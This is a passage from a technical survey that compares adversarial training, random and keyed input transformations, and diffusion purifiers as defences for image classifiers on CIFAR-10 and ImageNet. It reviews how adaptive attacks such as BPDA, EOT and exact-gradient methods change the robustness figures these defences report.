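5. Move the weights a small distance η against that gradient, averaged over the batch: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ, x + δ, y).

After each weight update, the trainer discards the attacked images because they were computed against the old weights. The next time an image comes up, PGD attacks it again from a new random start.

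The last step treats δ as a constant, although the most harmful δ changes whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is smooth and δ maximises it exactly. A small change in δ then has almost no effect on the loss, so the gradient computed with δ held fixed still points in the right direction. Neither condition holds here, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

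"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also found that adversarial training needs a large network. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although they learned normally from clean images. For CIFAR-10, the paper therefore used a standard ResNet made ten times wider. This network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. The 47.04% that later papers quote for PGD accuracy comes from a test with smaller steps.

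### TRADES and the choice between clean and robust accuracy

The min-max objective doesn't let the developer directly set how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) use a small example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* to show that the two can conflict. Suppose each input is a single number, and the number line is divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that has learned the stripes is always right on clean inputs, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker can push any input into the next stripe. A classifier that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

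An input counts towards robust error either because the classifier gets it wrong to begin with, or because the classifier gets it right but the input lies within ε of a decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues built a training method, TRADES, that penalises the two separately:

min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ].

The first term of the TRADES loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's output from its output on the clean image, without using the true label. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, writes this term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so PGD would get stuck if it started there. TRADES therefore starts the attack a tiny random distance away.

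The trade-off parameter is 1/λ, which many papers call β. Raising it puts more weight on a stable output. Zhang and colleagues varied it on a ResNet-18 with a budget of 0.031 and tested each network with 20 steps of PGD. Some of their results, in per cent:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
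| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As 1/λ increases, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raises robust accuracy by 15. Raising it from 2 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about the same amount but raises robust accuracy by only 2.4 points. On MNIST, by contrast, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, perhaps because the digits are easier to tell apart.

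The TRADES regularization weight is usually 6 on CIFAR-10. At that weight, a WideResNet-34-10 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% under PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES also leads under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, by 53.08% to 44.04%.

### Why one BIM-trained network scored 32% and another 48%

These figures cast doubt on the adversarially trained network in the PixelDefend paper, which kept only 32% accuracy under BIM at a budget of 8. Song and colleagues attacked it with only ten steps of BIM, while Dong and colleagues used 20 slightly larger steps and still measured 48.3% accuracy. The difference must come from the networks and how their developers trained them.

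One likely cause is that most of the perturbation budgets Song and colleagues used in training were below 8. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) reports that, on CIFAR-10, a model is most robust at a given budget when it was trained at that budget.

The network was also narrow. Its widest layers had 64 feature maps, compared with 640 in the widened ResNet of Mądry and colleagues, who had found that robust classification takes more capacity than ordinary classification.

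Song and colleagues computed their training attacks from the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones to prevent "label leaking", in which a network learns to infer the true label from the perturbation. Mądry and colleagues associate this problem with FGSM, whose single step produces a narrow set of easily recognised perturbations. For BIM, the precaution may have done more harm than good. When the network mislabels a training image, an attack based on the predicted label pushes the image away from the wrong label, possibly towards the right one, which gives the network an easier example to learn from.

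The experiments do not show how much each choice contributed, but together they could easily account for the 16 points. The original comparison looks quite different with TRADES as a stronger baseline, for which Dong and colleagues measured 56.8%. PixelDefend on the ResNet kept 46%, about 11 points less, even though the attack on it did not account for the purifier. Among the purified networks without adversarial training, only the VGG, at 61%, would still have been ahead.

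### Larger networks and generated training images

Baselines have improved a great deal since TRADES, and much of the gain came from using more training data. Adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates this with a ResNet-18 whose robust accuracy on test images peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell significantly as training continued. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a large network can learn to resist attacks on those images in ways that do not carry over to new ones.

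*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal et al., 2020) tested very large networks trained with and without images from outside CIFAR-10. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal et al., 2021) used images from generative models. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) used a newer diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10, so its method needed no additional real photographs.

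The table gives RobustBench's figures, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy is the lowest known for each network. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16 (WRN-70-16), the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a basic ResNet.

| Network | Architecture | Added images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
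| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | None | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | WRN-70-16 | From outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |

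On one architecture, robust accuracy rose from 57% to almost 71%, and clean accuracy rose by eight points. Better data can therefore improve both figures, which changing the TRADES parameter cannot do. The papers also changed other parts of the training recipe, so the gains are not all due to the images.

Larger networks reach higher robust accuracy on the same training data. Using the same 100 million generated images, Gowal and colleagues reached 58.50% with a ResNet-18, 63.38% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% with a WideResNet-70-16.

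The quality of the images seems to matter as much as their number. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists a WideResNet-28-10 trained with Wang and colleagues' method on 1 million generated images. It reached between 63% and 64%, depending on the length of training, which is about what Gowal and colleagues achieved with 100 million older generated images. With 20 million images, it reached 67.31%.

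Wang and colleagues' network would have removed most of DiffPure's lead over adversarial training, even if nobody had improved the attack on DiffPure. When Nie and colleagues compared the two defenses in 2022, DiffPure led by 5.4 points on a WideResNet-28-10. Their baseline had 87.50% clean accuracy, the same as the 2021 network of that size by Gowal and colleagues, which scores 63.38% on the full test set. Wang and colleagues' network scores almost four points higher.

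In April 2026, the leading RobustBench entry at 8/255 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained this model, a WideResNet-94-16, with TRADES on 300 million generated images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still lists it first in June 2026.

The runner-up, MeanSparse, shows that an added component can complicate the measurement. It inserts an operator into the leading network after training to make the network's internal features sparser. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack using BPDA lowers this to 73.10%, less than the original network's score.

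Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the ranking's newest model dates from 2024. Huang and colleagues have since trained a vision transformer, a different type of network, to 95.13% clean and 72.03% robust accuracy using 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. They also trained the classifier's internal features to resemble the diffusion model's, which added 0.7 points of robust accuracy and 0.8 points of clean accuracy.

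RobustBench reports the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models, which a purifier would have to exceed. It cannot show whether adversarial training beats purification, because its rules exclude randomised defences such as DiffPure.

### What adversarial training costs

The most visible drawback is lower clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks were 7.6 points less accurate on average, and none matched its ordinary counterpart. Over half the comparisons used a similar architecture because no figure was available for the exact one, but the exact matches alone give nearly the same gap, 7.9 points. On CIFAR-100, the average gap was 17.5 points.

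If anything, these averages understate how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses, since many of the robust networks had millions of extra training images and their ordinary counterparts generally did not. The best recent networks lose less. The ten most robust average 93.65% clean accuracy, about six points below the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Purification also lowers clean accuracy. DiffPure had 89.02% with a WideResNet-28-10, while Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network of the same size had 92.44%.

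The second drawback is the computation that adversarial training requires. Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network before the weights can be updated. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation. Their leading network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train on images of 32 by 32 pixels, and they predict from their scaling laws that accuracy would level off near 90% even with more computation. However, the developer only has to train the network once, while a purifier adds computation to every classification.

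The developer must also choose the budget before training. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, a developer who does not know the right value must train several networks to find it, which multiplies the computation. Guessing too high is safer than guessing too low. Mądry and colleagues found that a network does at least as well at budgets below its training budget, and Huang and colleagues' transformer, trained at 8/255, keeps 91.74% at 2/255. But a higher training budget usually lowers clean accuracy further, and a network may lose its robustness quickly once an attack exceeds the budget it trained on.

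### Attacks and norms outside the training

A network trained on FGSM learns to resist only that attack, as critics of adversarial training object, but training on PGD carries over to other attacks much better. Mądry and colleagues trained a network using seven steps of PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss. When they attacked it using 30 steps of PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, its accuracy was 46.8%, a point higher than under 20 steps with the cross-entropy loss. Attacks computed on other networks reduced accuracy less.

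TRADES held up in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000, its accuracy fell only from 56.61% to 56.43%. Accuracy was 57.95% under an attack with momentum and 61.38% under DeepFool. They also entered TRADES in a 2018 competition in which defences faced the five best attacks from other teams, who could see only the labels each defence returned. It came first among about 2,000 entries, and fooling it took changes 11% larger on average than fooling the runner-up.

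Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every gradient-based attack. This was slightly too optimistic, since AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of both their network and TRADES by about three percentage points. That loss is small compared with the collapses that better attacks have caused in many other defences.

Attacks measured in a different norm are a harder test of adversarial training. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so with pixel values between 0 and 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single value by 127 colour steps if the others stay the same. Training at 8/255 exposes the network to changes of at most 8 steps per value. A WideResNet-34-10 that Huang and colleagues list still kept 62.28% accuracy under L2 attacks of this size after ordinary adversarial training at 8/255, and their own best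 network kept 73.68%.

Training against the same norm as the attack still works much better. The best network on RobustBench's L2 ranking keeps 87.28% accuracy at the same budget. Gains in L-infinity accuracy at 8/255 do not always carry over to L2. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, trained with more generated images than their WideResNet-28-10, had higher L-infinity accuracy (70.69%, up from 67.31%) but lower L2 accuracy (69.78%, down from 70.25%).

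The objection is strongest when the attack makes a different kind of change from those used in training. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, the network trained on L-infinity attacks was less than 5% accurate when the attack moved pixels instead of recolouring them.

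## Simple transformations when the attack goes through them

Most results favouring preprocessing came from attacks on the classifier alone. Simple transformations and early purifiers lost nearly all their robustness when the attack was also computed through the preprocessor.

### How PixelDefend fell from 46% to 9%

PixelDefend kept 46% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 when the attack did not include it. When its designers ran BIM through the purifier, the gradient vanished in the long chain of predictions and the attack left the images unchanged. The pipeline usually labels unchanged images correctly, so the failed attack looked like robustness. Athalye and colleagues call vanishing gradients like these "obfuscated gradients", a term they also use for missing, wrong and random gradients.

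BPDA gets round the problem by replacing the whole chain with a differentiable stand-in when the attacker computes the gradient. Even a crude stand-in works here, because PixelDefend's defence radius keeps its output close to its input. At a budget of 0.031, the attack reduced accuracy to 9% on a classifier that was 95% accurate on clean images, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. The target was not an exact replica of the original defence, because it used PixelCNN++, a newer version of the generative model for which a trained copy was available.

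In the same study, Athalye and colleagues could not lower the 47% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for their adversarially trained network at this budget. PixelDefend had roughly matched that network under an attack that ignored its purifier, but it trailed by 38 points once the attack included the purifier.

The PixelDefend paper had also argued that few changes to an image could fool both a purifier and a separately trained classifier. Athalye and colleagues tested a similar idea on Defense-GAN, which replaces a picture of a handwritten digit with the closest picture that its generative model can produce. They searched the model's outputs and found pictures that looked like the original digit but received the wrong label. A perfect purifier would return such a picture unchanged, so a good model of the data is not enough to make an ordinary classifier safe. The real Defense-GAN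 does not always find the closest picture, which made it harder to attack than a perfect one, and BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence may be obfuscating gradients. A gradient-free attack may do better than a gradient-based one, a one-step attack may beat an iterative one, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. A larger budget should also raise the attack's success rate, and an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed. Of nine defences they examined from a 2018 machine-learning conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They completely broke six of these and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which is related to PixelDefend.

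### JPEG compression and adversarial training under the same attack

Attacking simpler preprocessors required no new techniques. Athalye and colleagues attacked JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction on ImageNet using BPDA, with the identity function as the stand-in for the preprocessor. They used EOT against random resizing, which scales a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and pads it with zeros to 331. The defence's designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, which prepared for a small fixed set of sizes and positions, and had dismissed an attack over the full range as computationally impossible. EOT only has to draw a fresh sample from that range at each step. It reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031, even though an image counted as broken only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten trials.

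Dong and colleagues compared preprocessing and adversarial training more directly by running one set of attacks on 16 published defences, eight for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. Their BIM took 20 steps of 0.15ε. At a budget of 8/255, each step changes a pixel value by 1.2 colour levels, so the value can move 24 levels in total, which is 1.5 times the width of the allowed range. The original BIM recipe allows a total of ten. They made the attacks adaptive by substituting an approximate gradient where a defence had no usable one and using the average gradient where it was random.

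They also used binary search to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each image, running the 20 steps again for each budget tried. At the median of these smallest budgets, the attack succeeds on half the images. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy in per cent at 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | BIM | NATTACK | BIM computed on another network | Median budget needed by BIM |
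|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-56) | 92.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.3 | 0.002 |
| JPEG compression | 80.9 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 58.9 | 0.008 |
| Trained on PGD | 87.3 | 48.3 | 48.6 | 70.2 | 0.030 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 0.037 |

JPEG compression makes the attack harder, raising the median budget it needs from about half a colour step to two. Adversarial training raises that budget to between seven and ten. At 8/255, the ResNet-56 with compression keeps almost no accuracy. Compression also lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy by nearly 12 points, so both adversarially trained networks are more accurate even without an attack. They are larger than the ResNet-56, which explains some of the difference in clean accuracy but hardly explains a gap of 45 points or more under BIM.

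NATTACK, which needs no gradients, cut JPEG's accuracy from 3.2% to zero, which suggests that BIM's approximate gradients made the defence look slightly stronger than it was. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) found a larger gap of the same kind. For two JPEG defences at 8/255, PGD with BPDA left 17% and 27% accuracy, while Square Attack, a random search, left 5% and 6%. Counting only images that survived every attack, accuracy was 0.6% and 2.3%.

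JPEG did not reduce the loss of accuracy even when the attacker had no access to the defended network. Dong and colleagues computed the attack on TRADES and tried the resulting images on other networks. The unprotected ResNet lost 22 points of accuracy, and with JPEG in front of it, it lost the same amount from a lower starting accuracy. The test did not include images attacked on an ordinary network, which might be easier to clean.

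The ImageNet results, on 1,000 images, follow the same pattern. The tested defences included JPEG compression, colour-depth reduction and random resizing, each in front of an Inception v3 network with 78.0% clean accuracy. JPEG and resizing each lowered clean accuracy by about one percentage point, and colour-depth reduction lowered it by 16. Under BIM, the most robust defence was a ResNet-152 with built-in denoising layers. Its developers had trained it on PGD examples at 16/255, and its clean accuracy was 64.3%. Dong and colleagues conclude that simple transformations improve only slightly on having no defence.

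Random resizing did much better when the attacker could only send images to the system and observe its answers. In most of these tests, it and another randomised defence beat all the others, including the adversarially trained networks. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the answers, which spoils the attacker's estimate of the gradient. Such results can mislead. One of their CIFAR-10 defences, which adds noise and averages several predictions, kept 79.7% accuracy under one query-based attack, but 48.6% under NATTACK and 23.5% under BIM with averaged gradients.

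### Where the robustness curves cross

TRADES beats the PGD-trained network on both of the usual measures, accuracy at 8/255 and median budget, but it does not lead at every budget. Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against ε and found TRADES ahead at 0.05 (about 13/255) but behind at 0.15 (about 38/255). The PGD-trained network is also more accurate on clean images, at 87.3% to 84.9%. The two curves therefore cross at least twice, once below 8/255 and once between 0.05 and 0.15.

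The curve shows, for every ε, the share of images that need a budget larger than ε before the attack succeeds. The second crossing means that a typical image needs a larger change to fool TRADES, but fewer images need a very large one. This can't be seen from the median or the score at 8/255, since each describes a single point on the curve. Dong and colleagues don't explain the crossing. Both networks have the same architecture and the same training budget of 8/255, so the training objective is a plausible cause. The attack may also contribute, because 20 steps may not be equally effective against both networks at budgets far above 8/255.

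Because the ranking can change with the budget or the number of iterations, Dong and colleagues advise researchers to publish whole curves. They also plot accuracy against the number of iterations or queries, and treat a defence that fails after 100 iterations as more resistant than one that fails after ten. Athalye and colleagues disagree. They argue that a defence that takes ten times as long to break is no more robust, and that an evaluator should not limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand iterations.

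### The 24-fold claim for a barrage of random transformations

Even if an attacker can break any single transformation, using many at once might still work as a defence. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) proposes this approach. Its defence, BaRT, has a pool of 25 transformations, including added noise, reduced colour precision and changes to the image's frequencies. For each image, it picks up to ten at random and applies them in random order with random settings. The attacker has to find one change that works against nearly all the combinations.

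Raff and colleagues computed their attacks through the defence and confirmed that they could defeat each transformation on its own every time. To attack the full barrage, they trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations, used those networks as substitutes in BPDA, and averaged gradients over up to 40 random runs. They claimed up to 24 times the accuracy of previous work on ImageNet, and some effectiveness at budgets as large as 32.

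NVIDIA's article about the project, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, gives the numbers behind the ratio. Under attack, a ResNet-50 with ten transformations had 36% accuracy, and an adversarially trained Inception v3 had 1.5%. On clean images, the ResNet-50 had 65% accuracy and the Inception v3 had 78%.

The ratio is large mainly because the adversarially trained model kept only 1.5%. An Inception v3 with no defence kept 0.7% in the same test, so the adversarial training had achieved almost nothing. The baseline was probably the Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with a one-step attack, which *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) mentions, or a similar network. According to *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), all earlier ImageNet defences had error rates of 99% under strong multi-step attacks. A better baseline was possible,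 because that paper successfully applied the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues to ImageNet a year before BaRT appeared.

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) also undermined BaRT's own 36% in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. They rebuilt the defence with help from its designers, who could not release their code or trained networks. They tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255, and varied only the source of the gradients. The table gives percentage accuracy for nearly the full set of transformations and for the 21 that an attacker can differentiate.

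| Gradients used by the attack | BaRT | BaRT, differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Trained stand-ins, as in the original test | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where possible, trained stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2 | – |
| Exact throughout | – | 26.1 |

Better gradients halved BaRT's accuracy with the same number of attack steps. The networks trained to stand in for the transformations did worse than the identity, which ignores them. Sitawarin and colleagues offer several reasons. Each stand-in had six small convolutional layers, so a pixel in its output could depend only on input pixels up to 11 places away, while cropping and rescaling a 224-pixel image can move a pixel much further. The stand-ins were also trained on unmodified images, but during the attack they received images that other transformations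 had already altered. And with up to ten stand-ins in a row, one bad approximation could ruin the whole gradient.

Sitawarin and colleagues then asked how good a defence of this kind could be. They assembled 33 transformations, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth versions, and used an automated search to tune their strengths and probabilities for robustness. The resulting defence had 70.8% accuracy on Imagenette under the standard EOT attack and 6.3% under a stronger attack.

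The standard attack averages the loss over n random versions of the image, t₁(x) to tₙ(x):

(1/n) · Σ L(f(tᵢ(x)), y).

The stronger attack first averages the network's raw class scores, F = (1/n) · Σ f(tᵢ(x)), and then raises the gap between the best wrong class and the right one:

max over j ≠ y of F_j, minus F_y.

This makes the gradients vary less from one random sample to the next. The attack also reduces the weight of gradients that pass through certain blocks of the network, and it adds momentum, so each step draws on earlier gradients as well as the latest one. Momentum alone lowered accuracy to 23%, the other two changes without momentum lowered it to 51%, and all three together lowered it to 6.3%. The attack still needed more than a thousand steps before its results levelled off, while ten are usually nearly enough for an ordinary network.

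AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained networks, overestimated the tuned defence's robustness. Combined with EOT, it left accuracy at 85.5%, close to the clean accuracy of 89.0%. Its component attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, which may result from one random draw and not recur on the next run.

Sitawarin and colleagues also trained networks with TRADES and the methods of Mądry and colleagues. The budgets are 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

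| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 78.3 | 37.1 | 81.9 | 45.3 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 46.9 |
| Tuned random transformations | 89.0 | 6.3 | 81.1 | 29.9 |

The 30% on CIFAR-10 is the best result for simple transformations under an attack designed to go through them. It is well above the near-zero figures for JPEG but 15 to 17 points below adversarial training at about the same clean accuracy. BaRT, at 25.2% on Imagenette, also falls below both adversarially trained networks. Sitawarin and colleagues report results under the strongest attack only for their own tuned defence, so BaRT's true accuracy could be much lower.

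The NVIDIA article also defended BaRT by arguing that breaking it would take too much computation. The original attacks took almost a year of computing time on a DGX, NVIDIA's server for AI work, and the article compares this to cryptography, where a code is safe if breaking it takes more computation than anyone can manage. The comparison is weak because cryptographers estimate the computation needed for the best attack they know, while the BaRT team measured it for an attack that did only half the damage possible.

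### Transformations with a secret key

Secrecy offers a different way to keep the attacker from computing gradients through the preprocessor. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, scramble every image with a secret key and train the classifier on scrambled images. Their method divides the picture into blocks, typically of four by four pixels, and treats the 48 colour values in every block in the same way. They tried three kinds of scrambling:

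- Pixel Shuffling puts the 48 values in a different order.
- Bit Flipping picks half of the values and replaces each value v with 255 − v.
- FFX Encryption picks half of the values and replaces each according to an encrypted lookup table.

The blocks stay in place, so a network can still learn to recognise the objects. With FFX Encryption, a ResNet-18 reached 92.30% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

AprilPyone and Kiya plotted accuracy under 50 steps of PGD at budgets up to 32/255. At 8/255, FFX Encryption was 91.48% accurate, less than a percentage point below its clean accuracy, while a network trained with "fast" adversarial training, which uses a one-step attack, was 46.44% accurate. At 32/255, FFX Encryption's accuracy was 64.86%. It also led on ImageNet at every budget they tested, with 71.43% at 8/255, although the adversarially trained ImageNet network was trained against perturbations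 of only 4/255.

The two curves were measured against different attackers. The attacker of the trained network knew everything about it, while the attacker of the scrambled network had its weights and the algorithm but not the key, and so computed the attack through a different transformation from the one the network used. AprilPyone and Kiya also assume that the attacker never sees the network's outputs for correctly scrambled images. This excludes the common case of a service whose provider holds the key and lets anyone submit images. Athalye and colleagues argue that any convincing test should at least let the attacker query the system. Replacing a leaked key also requires training the network again.

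Attackers might try to work out the key. For blocks of 48 values, Bit Flipping and FFX Encryption each have about 3 × 10¹³ possible patterns, and Pixel Shuffling has about 10⁶¹. AprilPyone and Kiya searched for the pattern by starting with a random one, swapping two of its entries, and keeping the swap if the network became more accurate on a batch of 128 images. After ten rounds, PGD with the estimated key succeeded on 77.76% of images protected by Bit Flipping, but on less than 4% with either of the other methods. FFX Encryption has as many patterns as Bit Flipping, so its resistance did not come from the number of patterns. A partly correct key apparently helps the attacker a lot with Bit Flipping and very little with the other two methods.

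Rusu and colleagues found an attack on Pixel Shuffling that does not need the key at all. Their method, parametric bypass approximation, keeps the stolen classifier f fixed and trains a new network h to stand in front of it:

min over ψ of E [ L(f(h_ψ(x)), y) ],

where ψ stands for the weights of h. The new network does not have to imitate the scrambling. It only has to turn ordinary images into something that the classifier labels correctly, and the attacker can train it on the original training data. PGD then runs on f(h(x)), with h in both the forward and the backward pass. Substitutes in both passes had failed against PixelDefend, but h has learned from the defended classifier itself. At 8/255, the attack reduced Pixel Shuffling from 96.98% clean accuracy to 0%. Rusu and colleagues did not report a test on FFX Encryption, which leaves its 91.48% without a comparable challenge.

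Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defence that resisted attacks better. It fits a small neural network to each image, starting from a secret random seed, and gives the classifier that network's internal activations instead of pixels. The defended classifier had 93.08% clean accuracy. At 8/255, its accuracy was 82% under attacks computed on a single ordinary network, 37% under attacks computed on 23 different networks together, and 35% under the bypass attack. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that the classifier is robust, and they found that its bypass version had 0% accuracy under PGD, so any protection comes from the secret transformation. By then the best adversarially trained networks kept more than 60% accuracy at the same budget, with nothing hidden from the attacker.

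## Diffusion purifiers and the quality of the attacker's gradients

Simple transformations provided little or no robustness once attacks accounted for them. Diffusion purifiers are harder to judge because their gradients are hard to compute. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. Nie and colleagues attacked the whole pipeline and measured 70.64% accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, about five points higher than adversarial training. But their gradients were approximate, and researchers who computed better ones have since measured accuracies between about 42% and 47%.

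### Three ways to differentiate a long chain of denoising steps

DiffPure removes its noise in 100 small steps, and each step is a full pass through a large neural network. Let D be the step that turns the image xₜ into the slightly cleaner xₜ₋₁, using fresh random noise zₜ. The attacker wants to know how the classifier's loss L depends on the original input. The chain rule supplies the answer one step at a time, starting from the finished image and working backwards:

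∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂xₜ₋₁ · ∂D(xₜ, zₜ)/∂xₜ.

Every step of this calculation needs xₜ and all the values the network computed from it. Standard software keeps these values in memory from the forward pass, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes.

Nie and colleagues avoided the problem with the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a continuous process. If the image changes at a rate f(x, s) plus noise as time s passes, then the gradient a = ∂L/∂x follows an equation of its own,

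da/ds = −a · ∂f/∂x,

and the attacker can solve it backwards from the finished image. The method reconstructs the intermediate images along the way instead of storing them, so memory use stays constant however long the chain is. In theory the gradient is exact. In practice a numerical solver handles both equations, and its errors carry over into the gradient.

Lee and Kim instead proposed computing the gradient through a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker differentiates through a shortened chain while the defence still runs its full one. Against DiffPure, they used 20 steps rather than 100. Memory use still grows with the number of surrogate steps, and the gradient is approximate because the surrogate differs slightly from the real purifier.

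Gradient checkpointing gives exact gradients. The attacker stores only the intermediate images and the random noise, which take up little space. For each step of the backward pass, the attacker loads the stored image, reruns that denoising step, applies the chain rule and frees the memory. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) used a closely related procedure to handle a chain of 1,000 steps on one graphics processor, whereas the standard method could not reach 30. Du and colleagues found that recomputing each step takes twice as long as standard backpropagation.

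They also ran all three methods against DiffPure on the same hardware. The accuracies below are percentages for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the classifier's outputs averaged over 50 runs of the purifier.

| Method | Memory as the chain gets longer | Gradient | Minutes per image | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | Constant | Approximate in practice | 23 | 91.7 |
| Surrogate | Grows with the steps the attacker keeps | Approximate | 4 | 50.6 |
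| Checkpointing | Nearly constant | Exact | 18 | 41.8 |

The adjoint attack, run on only 100 images, barely worked and was the slowest. The surrogate attack started from a clean accuracy of 87.1%, compared with 93.3% for the exact attack, so the gap between these two attacks is wider than it appears in the last column.

### DiffPure and GDMP under the surrogate attack

Lee and Kim attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with 200 steps of PGD and averaged the gradient over 20 random runs at each step (EOT). DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy when the gradients came from the adjoint method and 46.8% when they came from the surrogate. The attack was weaker when the surrogate used fewer steps, with accuracy at 50.1% for ten surrogate steps and 62.9% for four.

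One version of DiffPure, with a deterministic reverse process and only ten steps, was small enough to check approximate gradients against exact ones. Its accuracy under attack was 70.5% with gradients from the adjoint method, 36.0% with exact gradients, and 36.4% with gradients from a four-step surrogate, so in this case shortening the chain barely weakened the attack. Randomness also appears to contribute less to DiffPure's robustness when the attacker has better gradients. Nie and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell by 31 points when they made the reverse process deterministic, but with Lee and Kim's better gradients, the random and deterministic versions differ by only 11 points.

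The robust accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell further. GDMP purifies each image four times and, while denoising, guides the result towards the input to preserve its content. Its designers had tested it with BPDA, which leaves the purifier out of the gradient. Lee and Kim measured a robust accuracy of 75.6% under BPDA and 24.1% under the surrogate attack. They then varied the similarity measure used for the guidance.

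| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| Squared error | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| Structural similarity | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

A designer who relied on BPDA would see almost no difference in robustness and would pick the structural similarity version for its clean accuracy, even though it is the least robust of the three. Guidance reduces robustness because it keeps the output close to the input, which contains the adversarial perturbation.

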